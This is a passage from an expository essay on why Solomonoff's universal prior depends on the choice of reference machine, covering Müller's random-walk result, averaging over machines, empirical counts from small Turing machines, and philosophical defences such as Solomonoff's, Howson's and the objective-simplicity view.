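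The hope is that, in the long run, the walk spends a definite share of its time at each machine. These shares would be a stationary distribution $\pi$, which one more step leaves unchanged:

$$\pi(D)=\sum_C \pi(C)\,p(C\to D),$$

where $p(C\to D)$ is the probability of moving from $C$ to $D$ in one step. A machine would be probable if probable machines often turn into it.

A toy version with only the good and bad machines works as intended. Suppose the good machine turns into the bad one with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ and the bad one always turns into the good one. The walk then spends only about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ of its time at the bad machine. We could average the priors of all the machines, weighting each by the share of time the walk spends at that machine, and the result wouldn't depend on where the walk started.

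### Why the walk never settles

Müller proved that the random walk on the set of all universal machines has no stationary distribution. The proof builds a path of machines that the walk can follow forever.

- Take any universal machine $U$. The machine $M_1$ divides its input into blocks of 1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on.
- If a block consists only of zeros, $M_1$ behaves as $U$ on the rest of the input. This makes $M_1$ universal.
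- If the input ends before any such block appears, $M_1$ prints as many ones as there were complete blocks.

$M_1$ becomes a slightly different machine, $M_2$, after its first block, unless that block is 0. The next block has 2 bits, and $M_2$ becomes $M_3$ unless that block is 00, and so on. Each machine on the path is universal because a block of zeros leads to $U$. The machines are all different because $M_i$ prints $i-1$ ones if it gets no further input.

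A block of $i$ random bits contains only zeros with probability $2^{-i}$, so the walk continues from $M_i$ to $M_{i+1}$ with probability $1-2^{-i}$. The probability that it never leaves the path is therefore

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-i}\right)=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac78\cdots\approx 0.289.$$

So a walk that starts at $M_1$ has at least a 28.9 per cent chance of never returning. Because any universal machine can eventually turn into any other, either every machine recurs with certainty or none does. The walk therefore visits each machine only finitely often, and the long-run probability of its being at any given machine is zero. A stationary distribution would have to give every machine probability zero, but under countable additivity its probabilities must also sum to 1, so no such distribution exists.

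Müller compares $M_1$ to a computer virus because it mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself. The walk is much like de Finetti's lottery, since it always moves to some machine, but the probability that it is at any particular machine tends to zero.

### Restricted sets of machines

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. Müller constructs one such set by choosing a reset word $u$ of at least two bits and a suitable universal machine $U$, then modifying every machine so that it starts to behave as $U$ whenever $u$ appears in its input. He restricts the walk to the modified machines that can imitate all the others in the set.

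From any of these machines, the next random bits spell out $u$ with probability at least $2^{-\ell(u)}$, which returns the walk to the modified version of $U$. The walk therefore spends at least that share of its time at the modified $U$ and can't drift away forever, even though the set of machines is infinite. The resulting probabilities do not depend on the starting machine. They also give each string a probability, which is the chance that the walk is at a machine that prints the string when it gets no further input.

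However, the theorist still has to choose $u$ and $U$, and a bad choice can be as harmful as a bad reference machine. Suppose $U$, and therefore the modified $U$, prints a particular string of a million random bits when it gets no input. If the reset word has two bits, the walk spends at least a quarter of its time at the modified $U$, so this string gets a probability of at least 1/4. The good machine gave such a string a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and the walk was meant to justify preferring that value.

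Perhaps one restricted set is more natural than all the others. Müller gives a general argument against this, based on renaming the outputs. Let $\sigma$ be a computable permutation of the finite strings, and suppose $C$ imitates $D$ after reading the prefix $x$, so that $C(xp)=D(p)$ for every input $p$. Applying $\sigma$ to both sides gives

$$\sigma(C(xp))=\sigma(D(p)).$$

So the renamed version of $C$ imitates the renamed version of $D$ after reading the same prefix. If we rename the outputs of every machine in a set, the interpreter lengths and the probabilities of moving from one machine to another stay the same. If the original set has a stationary distribution, the renamed set has one too, in which each renamed machine has the same probability as its original.

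For example, a renaming could swap a string of a million zeros with a string of a million random bits. The renamed set then gives the random string whatever probability the original set gave the zeros. Interpreter lengths are identical in both sets, so we can't use them to tell which set is the natural one. The proposal to accept only machines with short interpreters for one another doesn't help, for the same reason.

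We could instead require a set to contain the renamed versions of all its machines. For example, if inverting every output bit of a machine in the set always gives another machine in the set, then 10111 and 01000 must have the same probability. This removes the preferences of individual machines. But if the set allows enough renamings to turn each string into infinitely many others, those strings must all have the same probability, which is impossible when there are infinitely many of them. The set of all universal machines allows every computable renaming, which gives a second proof that this set has no stationary distribution.

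Müller connects renaming with a choice physicists face. To define the complexity of a gas's state, they must first encode the state as a string, and they could list the particles' positions before their velocities or after them. If both encodings are computable and lose no information, a computable permutation turns one into the other, and the state's complexity can change. He concludes that no method, including his own, can completely remove the dependence on the machine.

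The argument is convincing for methods that use only relations between machines, such as which machines can imitate which others and how many bits that takes. It doesn't rule out a reason from outside the theory for preferring one encoding, but someone would have to supply it. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful.

### Averaging over machines

Without a stationary distribution, a theorist could still choose weights for the machines and average their predictions. But the result is equivalent to choosing one machine, so averaging is no more neutral.

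Let $\xi_1,\xi_2,\dots$ be universal mixtures, each written with its own weights $w_{ji}$ on the same list of hypotheses $\nu_i$. Give mixture $j$ the weight $h_j$. Then

$$\sum_j h_j\,\xi_j(x)=\sum_j h_j\sum_i w_{ji}\,\nu_i(x)=\sum_i\Big(\sum_j h_j\,w_{ji}\Big)\nu_i(x).$$

The sum in brackets is a new weight for hypothesis $i$. The new weights are positive and add up to at most 1. If a computation can approximate all the $h_j$ and $w_{ji}$ from below, it can also approximate the new weights from below. The average is therefore a universal mixture, and by the equivalence theorem it is the prior of a single universal machine.

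For the two machines with three code words, weighting the machines equally gives "zeros forever" and "four zeros, then ones" a weight of 3/8 each. After 0000, the average gives another 0 a probability of exactly 1/2. If the original machine has weight 0.9 and the swapped one 0.1, this probability is 0.632. Different weights on the two machines can produce any value between 0.335 and 0.665, so the disagreement about the next bit becomes a disagreement about how to weight the machines.

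Young proved in 2026 that averaging doesn't exclude any universal prior either. The class of averages that give every universal mixture a positive, lower semicomputable weight is exactly the class of universal mixtures.

The calculation above shows that every such average is a universal mixture. For the converse, let $\xi$ be any universal mixture and $A$ any average of this kind. $A$ is itself on the list of hypotheses, so $\xi$ gives it some positive weight. Choose a number $\delta$ smaller than that weight, remove this much of $A$ from $\xi$, and rescale the rest:

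$$\xi'=\frac{\xi-\delta A}{1-\delta}.$$

Every hypothesis still has a positive weight in $\xi'$, so $\xi'$ is a universal mixture. Rearranging gives $\xi=(1-\delta)\,\xi'+\delta A$. Since $A$ gives some weight to every universal mixture, the right-hand side is an average over all of them, with most of the weight on $\xi'$. So the arbitrary prior $\xi$ is also an average over all machines. Averaging these averages gives the same class again, so further levels of averaging don't narrow the choice.

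Another obstacle is practical, since no computation can decide which machines are universal, so nobody can list exactly the universal ones. Young's theorem avoids this problem because it also allows lists that include other machines.

Young averaged over machines so that data could determine which machine to favour. If the data consist of many separate sequences from the same source, each sequence can update the weights on the machines. Suppose the original and swapped machines start with equal weights, and each of ten separate sequences begins with 00000. The original machine gives that beginning a probability of 0.504 and the swapped one 0.254, so after the ten sequences the odds are about 950 to 1 in favour of the original. The limit on the total excess loss for such a data set depends on the starting weight of the true source. As he acknowledges, the method depends on the starting weights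 for the machines in the same way that Solomonoff's method depends on the reference machine.

### Counting what small machines print

Jean-Paul Delahaye, Hector Zenil and Fernando Soler-Toscano have taken a more empirical approach. They run very many small Turing machines, count how often the machines print each string, and treat frequent strings as simple.

In one common format, a machine with $n$ states and two symbols follows a table with $2n$ entries. Each entry tells the machine either to write a symbol, move left or right and go to one of the $n$ states, or to write a symbol and halt. That makes $4n+2$ possible instructions per entry, and $(4n+2)^{2n}$ machines:

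| States | Machines |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 7,529,536 |
| 4 | 11,019,960,576 |
| 5 | 26,559,922,791,424 |

We can check the smallest case by hand. When all 36 one-state machines start on a tape of zeros, 12 halt at the first step, six printing 0 and six printing 1. The rest move to another zero and repeat the same instruction forever. Among the two-state machines, 1,000 print 0 and halt at the first step, and another 1,000 do the same with 1. A further 800 halt at the second step after visiting two cells, 200 for each of the four two-bit strings. Shorter strings are already more frequent, although we built in no preference for them.

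The method turns an abstract probability into a count, at least for tables small enough to work out which machines never halt. But it gives all tables of a given size equal weight, which applies the principle of indifference to tables instead of input bits, so the frequencies depend on the format of the table. Suppose the instruction "write 1 and halt" becomes "write 10111 and halt". The new format can still express every computation, but half of the one-state machines that halt now print 10111.

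If several familiar formats rank short strings similarly, that is evidence about the formats people tend to invent, and it would support the hope that ordinary machines agree fairly well in practice. It can't show that the shared order is right, because the comparison left out the altered format, which is just as capable.

Frequencies are also hard to convert into complexities. For a universal machine, the complexity of a string equals minus the logarithm of its output probability, but only up to a constant that depends on the machine. For strings of a dozen bits, this constant may be larger than all the differences the method is meant to measure. And a collection of small tables isn't a universal machine, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

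Neural networks also favour simple functions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function of seven binary inputs it computed each time. There are about $3\times10^{38}$ such functions, and their probabilities fell roughly exponentially with their complexity, as estimated by a measure based on Lempel-Ziv file compression. A wider spread of random parameters weakened this preference, though the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. Networks with the weaker preference made more errors on simple targets after training on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. Sterkenburg, discussing the version published in 2025, finds the result interesting but objects to treating this preference as a stand-in for the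 universal prior. Every computable predictor favours short descriptions under some way of measuring length, so the experiment identifies one inductive bias, which matches one type of compression. In his view, researchers should now find out which kinds of data that bias suits.

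## If the choice cannot be removed, is that a defect?

People who call a choice arbitrary may mean that logic doesn't force it, or that whoever made it had no reason for it. Suppose a doctor starts with a 5 per cent probability that a patient has a certain disease, because one in twenty earlier patients with the same symptoms had it. The rules of probability don't force that figure, but the doctor has a good reason for it, unlike a doctor who chose it by rolling dice.

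Logic doesn't determine the choice of reference machine, and attempts to find a natural one have failed. The choice is a defect only if people need a reason for it and can't have one. A doctor can base a prior on earlier patients, but a universal prior is supposed to apply before any observation.

### Experience built into the machine

Solomonoff came to think that the choice of reference machine should reflect experience. In *Algorithmic Probability* (2009), he recalls that he long considered the dependence on the machine "a serious flaw in the concept" and looked for an objective alternative. By 2009 he called this dependence a desirable feature. In his view, all probability is subjective to the extent that it depends on what the statistician knows before seeing the data, whatever the statistical technique. In his own method, the reference machine encodes this knowledge.

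Solomonoff scores each model by adding the length of its program to the number of bits needed to encode the data with the model's help. A model's weight given the data is 2 to the minus its score, so lower scores get more weight. Suppose model A has a 400-bit program and encodes a small chemical data set in 1,000 bits, while model B has a 300-bit program and encodes the data in 1,050 bits. B has the lower score, 1,350 against 1,400. A chemist might use a machine with built-in instructions for common reactions, on which A's program takes only 200 bits. A's score then drops to 1,200, while B's stays at 1,350. With ten times as much data of the same kind, A has the lower score on both machines, so the chemist's knowledge matters most when data are scarce. Solomonoff acknowledges that the choice of machine can change the results considerably with small samples, which are common in artificial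 intelligence.

According to a summary in Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, a 2003 report goes further and states that good predictions usually require a different universal distribution for each problem domain. "Universal" then means only that the prior covers every computable hypothesis, not that it suits every problem. Another abstract from that year describes a "baby machine", a learning system that starts with very simple problems and uses its solutions to build a probability distribution for harder ones. There is therefore a reason for its prior on each new problem, as there was for the doctor's 5 per cent.

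*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes keeping this knowledge in a memory bank $M$, separate from a plain machine $U$, much as Rathmanner and Hutter give the machine background knowledge as an extra input. The separation makes it easier to inspect what someone has assumed, but it doesn't distinguish knowledge from prejudice. If $U$ treats the contents of its memory as the beginning of its program, an interpreter for any universal machine can serve as $M$. The memory could hold a table of chemical reactions or an instruction to flip every bit from the fifth onwards. The proposal also leaves open which machine counts as plain.

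### Counting the same evidence twice

A physicist might choose a machine on which the known laws of physics have short programs, because those laws have passed many tests. If the physicist then updates on the same tests, they count that evidence twice.

Suppose hypothesis A starts at odds of 1 to 100 against its only rival, and a clinical trial favours A by a factor of 32. A's probability should then be 24 per cent. Counting the trial twice raises this to 91 per cent.

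The data can legitimately be built into the machine. After the data $x$, the mixture $\xi$ gives a continuation $y$ the probability $\xi(xy)/\xi(x)$. As a function of $y$, this is itself a universal prior, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect predictions. (The factor is needed because $1/\xi(x)$ may be impossible to approximate from below.) So some universal machine, without being given $x$, makes exactly the predictions that the old machine makes after $x$. The physicist may either change to the new machine or update the old one, but doing both would count the data twice.

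A defender of tuned machines can argue that the evidence supports the machine as well as the laws. The laws of physics turned out to be short in ordinary programming languages, which would be a surprising coincidence if those languages were a bad guide to the world. This argument is sound for someone who began with some weight on several machines and updated those weights. But those initial weights were already a prior, and the shortness of the laws counts as evidence because of that prior. The ordinary machine's success so far also equally supports a machine that has made the same predictions until now but will differ tomorrow.

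Experience can therefore give a reason for preferring one machine to another, but only relative to some earlier machine. If we keep asking for reasons, we eventually reach a machine that nobody chose on the basis of experience. Solomonoff's defence works for a statistician who already has background knowledge, but it doesn't give a reason for the first prior.

### The prior as a premise

Many Bayesians don't think the first prior needs a reason. Sterkenburg describes Howson as more committed than most to treating Bayesianism as a kind of logic, with soundness and completeness theorems. Just as logic doesn't supply the premises of an argument, Bayes' rule doesn't supply the prior. On this view, choosing a reference machine is just one way to state one's inductive assumptions.

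One objection is that this permits any conclusion. Sterkenburg cites Max Albert's argument that, with hindsight, one can present any conclusion as the result of some Bayesian inference. Sterkenburg replies that hindsight is the wrong perspective for someone who still has to decide how to proceed. A person who commits to a prior before the data arrive can't adapt it to the conclusion, and a bad prior may have serious consequences. He also reports that Chloé de Canson disputes whether justifying induction relative to assumptions counts as a success.

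The reliability theorems for the universal prior depend on dominance, which every universal machine provides, so Sterkenburg concludes that simplicity plays no part in explaining the prior's reliability. If so, the prior lacks the link between simplicity and good prediction that seemed to make it more than a free choice of premises.

A commenter in *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction*, an online discussion, reaches a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. If we learned that the universe is finite and that no program above some length could ever run in it, only finitely many programs would remain. We could then give them all equal weight, or even favour the longest, and prediction would still work.

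The table shows the effect of such a change when the maximum program length is 1,000 bits and every program is a separate hypothesis. It gives the most, in bits, by which a mixture's log loss can exceed that of a given program.

| Weights | One-bit program | 1,000-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| Each length gets the same total weight | 11 | 1,010 |
| Every program gets the same weight | 1,001 | 1,001 |
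| Each extra bit doubles a program's weight | 1,999 | 1,000 |

The guarantee holds in every row, but the trade-off in the first row looks especially favorable. Compared with equal weights, it adds 9 bits for the longest programs and removes 990 for the shortest ones. A defender of simplicity could say this is a good bet even for someone with no idea which program is true.

However, the same trade-off is available for programs of any length. The one-bit programs can have a large weight because there are only two of them, and we can give any two programs a large weight with little loss to the rest. If we swapped their weights with those of two 1,000-bit programs, the longer programs would save the 990 bits instead. The table is therefore a reason to favour a few hypotheses strongly, but not a reason to choose the short ones.

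Another participant accepts that Occam's razor would not apply in a finite universe. The first commenter finds this absurd, because a principle meant to help people think here and now shouldn't depend on whether space is discrete at the smallest scales. This is a fair objection to anyone who bases the razor on the infinite length of the list, but it doesn't affect someone who believes for other reasons that the world is simple.

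### The defenders' answer

Defenders have a better argument, which starts with equal weights and still favours simple behaviour. Suppose all inputs of exactly 1,000 bits have the same weight. If the first 10 bits determine everything the machine prints, the other 990 can take any values, so $2^{990}$ inputs, or 1/1024 of the total, produce the same output. Behaviour that requires all 1,000 bits gets a weight of only $2^{-1000}$. The preference for simplicity thus follows from counting inputs and doesn't have to be assumed. But the machine determines which behaviour requires 10 bits and which requires 1,000, so this is again indifference over the input.

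Defenders can also treat the universal prior as an ideal that real methods approximate by including as many hypotheses as possible and weighting them by simplicity. Sterkenburg compares this with ideal epistemology, the search for norms that no limited reasoner could fully satisfy. He doubts that the advice to weight hypotheses by simplicity adds anything, since every computable predictor favours short descriptions under some code. That code describes a string of probability $P$ in about $-\log_2 P$ bits.

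For example, Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts each bit using only the counts of earlier ones and zeros, gives 100 ones in a row a code length of 7 bits. A string of 90 ones with 10 zeros scattered at random takes 51 bits. A 100-bit string that alternates between 0 and 1 takes 103 bits, so it counts as more complex than the random scatter. Most people would say the code is a poor measure of simplicity. To turn that judgement into advice, we need to know which codes are good measures, and we can't get that from the theorems.

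The defenders' remaining option is to say that the world is simple when described in the kinds of codes people find natural. If so, a prior that favours short programs on an ordinary machine will learn faster than most others. This claim about the world may well be true, but it is a substantive inductive assumption of the kind that Howson's view allows.

### Simplicity that doesn't depend on a language

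A more ambitious defence is that some machines really are simpler than others, whatever language anyone uses to describe them. On this view, sufficiently intelligent beings anywhere would tend to agree about which machines are simple, and preferring those machines would be no more arbitrary than preferring true premises.

Much of the appeal comes from examples. A machine with one arbitrary prediction built in seems to have a useless part, which an engineer could remove without making the machine less capable. An ordinary machine seems to have no such part. Looking for such a part seems to test simplicity without counting bits in any language.

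The test doesn't give a unique answer, though. $W$, the machine that flips $U$'s output after the first trillion bits, looks like $U$ with an unnecessary part. But $U$ is equally $W$ with those bits flipped back, so an engineer who started with $W$ as a single unit would say that $U$ has the extra part. To decide between them, we need to know which parts are basic, and that is Goodman's question about which words are primitive.

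Physics could answer that question. An engineer building $W$ out of wheels or transistors would have to add a counter of about 40 bits, which $U$ does not need. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* proposes a physical measure of complexity as an objective standard, and justifies this by assuming that some theory of everything accurately describes the physical processes in our universe. It adds that larger-scale problems would still be infeasible without prior information about them.

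Choosing the machine that is easiest to build is the most concrete version of objective simplicity, because people who disagree about language can agree on what it takes to build a machine. But they learned what is easy to build from experience of this world, and a different machine might be easiest to build in a world with different laws. A prior based on our physics therefore already contains evidence about our physics, and can't serve as the neutral starting point from which we learn it. It is much more reasonable as a standard for people who already know some physics, but it then amounts to Solomonoff's defence.

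Objective simplicity would matter most where evidence cannot decide between hypotheses. Suppose one program simulates the laws of physics directly and prints everything a person will ever observe. Another runs a much simpler artificial world for a very long time, until something in that world simulates our physics, and then prints the same observations. For predicting observations, the two programs count as one hypothesis. But if we want to know which one describes the real world, no observation will ever change their relative weights. Someone who believes in objective simplicity can say that the simpler description is more likely to be true, while anyone else can favor one only because their chosen reference machine gives it more weight.

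No account of objective simplicity is widely accepted. Objective simplicity might still exist, since people could judge temperature reliably before they had a theory of heat. But thermometers made of different materials largely agreed, which gave people reason to believe the thermometers were measuring something real. Measures of simplicity agree well on extreme cases but less well on others, and it is hard to tell how much of their agreement reflects the world and how much reflects human brains.

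### Claims that hold on every machine

A theorist can also avoid relying on the choice by asserting only what is true for every universal machine. This is standard in algorithmic information theory, where the main theorems hold for all universal machines and leave the constants unspecified.

*Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) applies this approach to a theory called Algorithmic Idealism. In this structured debate, Müller, who studied the random walk from machine to machine that never settles, defends the theory and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen criticises it. The theory describes an observer's state at each moment as a string of bits and takes the chance of the next bit from a universal prior. By definition, its statistical claims are only those that don't depend on the choice of machine, provided the machine stays the same as more bits arrive.

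Müller points out that universal priors agree more closely than ordinary probability distributions do. For example, a run of 1,000 heads is about 400 million times as likely with a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time as with a fair coin, and this ratio grows without limit as the run gets longer. For two universal priors, the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the same sequence always stays between two fixed positive numbers, however long the sequence is.

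A bounded ratio is enough for many statements about the long run to hold on every universal machine. For example, the probability of another 1 after $n$ ones tends to 1 as $n$ grows. Much less holds on every machine for finite data, because for any continuation, we can rig a machine to predict it.

We can do somewhat better by limiting the interpreters. The bounds on $M_U$ and $M_V$ imply that

$$\frac{M_V(x1)}{M_V(x0)}\;\le\;2^{\,c_{UV}+c_{VU}}\;\frac{M_U(x1)}{M_U(x0)},$$

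and the same holds with 0 and 1 exchanged. With 200-bit interpreters in both directions, the odds for the next bit can differ by a factor of up to $2^{400}$. After a billion ones, an ordinary machine gives odds of something like $2^{40}$ against a zero, far too few to survive such a factor. And there are machines with fairly short interpreters that do predict a zero at that point, because they have a one-bit program for "a billion ones, then zeros".

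Bounds on the total error are more useful. Suppose "every bit is 1" has a 20-bit program on $U$, and consider any machine $V$ that can imitate $U$ with a prefix of at most 200 bits. The probability $V$ gives the correct bit may fall short of 1 at each prediction, but these shortfalls add up to at most about $0.69\times 220\approx 152$. So at most about 15,200 of the first million predictions can give a zero more than 1 per cent probability. This bound holds for every such machine, but it doesn't tell us which predictions these are. The invariance-only view can therefore support claims about averages over a long record, but usually not about what happens next.

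Müller does want to predict what an observer will experience next. In some cosmological models, brains that form by random fluctuation, with false memories, vastly outnumber ordinary observers. An observer who might be one of these Boltzmann brains seems to have reason to expect to disintegrate at any moment. Müller argues that the observer's next experience will probably be ordinary, however many such brains exist, because an orderly continuation of an orderly past is easier to compress than a chaotic one.

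For any particular past, though, some rigged machine predicts chaos. So for a given observer at a given moment, the claim that order will continue depends on the choice of machine. It holds regardless of that choice only if we fix the machine first and then consider increasingly long pasts. Müller recommends choosing the prior long before an unusual situation arises, and he concedes that the theory doesn't quite provide concrete numbers.

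He compares the position with perturbation theory in physics, where calculations are valid only if some quantity is small, and physicists manage without an exact definition of "small". The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because physicists can measure the quantity, which is about 1/137 for electromagnetism, and check their results by experiment. The length of an interpreter is not defined until someone has chosen the machines. In practice, people who use these theorems have ordinary machines in mind, which brings back the question of what makes a machine ordinary.

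### Weights as degrees of concern

The last response treats the weight of a hypothesis as a measure of how much a person cares about what happens if it is true, rather than how strongly they believe it. Two people with different reference machines then differ in what they value, and neither has made a mistake about the world. Few people expect logic to determine a person's values, such as whether they care more about their own children than about strangers, so on this view having to choose a machine is not a defect.

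There is a serious argument in its favour. Suppose a person has observed $x$ and must choose an action $a$, whose value is $u_i(a)$ if hypothesis $i$ is true. Bayesian decision theory recommends the action with the largest

$$\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)\,u_i(a).$$

Choices depend only on the product of weight and value. A weight of 0.2 with a value of 4 contributes as much as a weight of 0.8 with a value of 1. Nobody can tell from people's choices alone whether they consider a hypothesis likely or care a great deal about it, so interpreting the weights as concern rather than belief leaves their behaviour unchanged.

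Evidence still matters under this formula. If hypothesis $i$ gave the data $x$ probability zero, a choice made after seeing $x$ has no effect in the worlds that $i$ describes, so the person can ignore $i$ when making that choice. They make the same decisions as they would by updating with Bayes' rule, without treating the weights as probabilities.

However, the formula still contains ordinary probabilities. $\nu_i(x)$ is the chance of the data if hypothesis $i$ is true, and the concern view does not cover it unless chance is reinterpreted as well. Anyone who reinterprets chance would have to explain why a coin lands heads about half the time both for people who care only about heads and for people who care only about tails.

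The greater problem with treating weights as concerns rather than beliefs is that the question of what is likely no longer has an answer. Most people who ask whether the sun will rise tomorrow want a prediction, and an account of what they care about doesn't give them one. Suppose one person's machine predicts that the next bit is 1 and another's predicts 0. If weights are beliefs, one of them is about to lose more bits, so both have a reason to examine their assumptions beforehand. If weights are concerns, the two people don't disagree about anything, and neither can ask the other for evidence. The same applies to the agent with the dogmatic prior, which does nothing forever because it assigns a high probability to any other action leading to hell. It would merely care most about the worlds in which doing nothing is best, so it would not be wrong about its situation.
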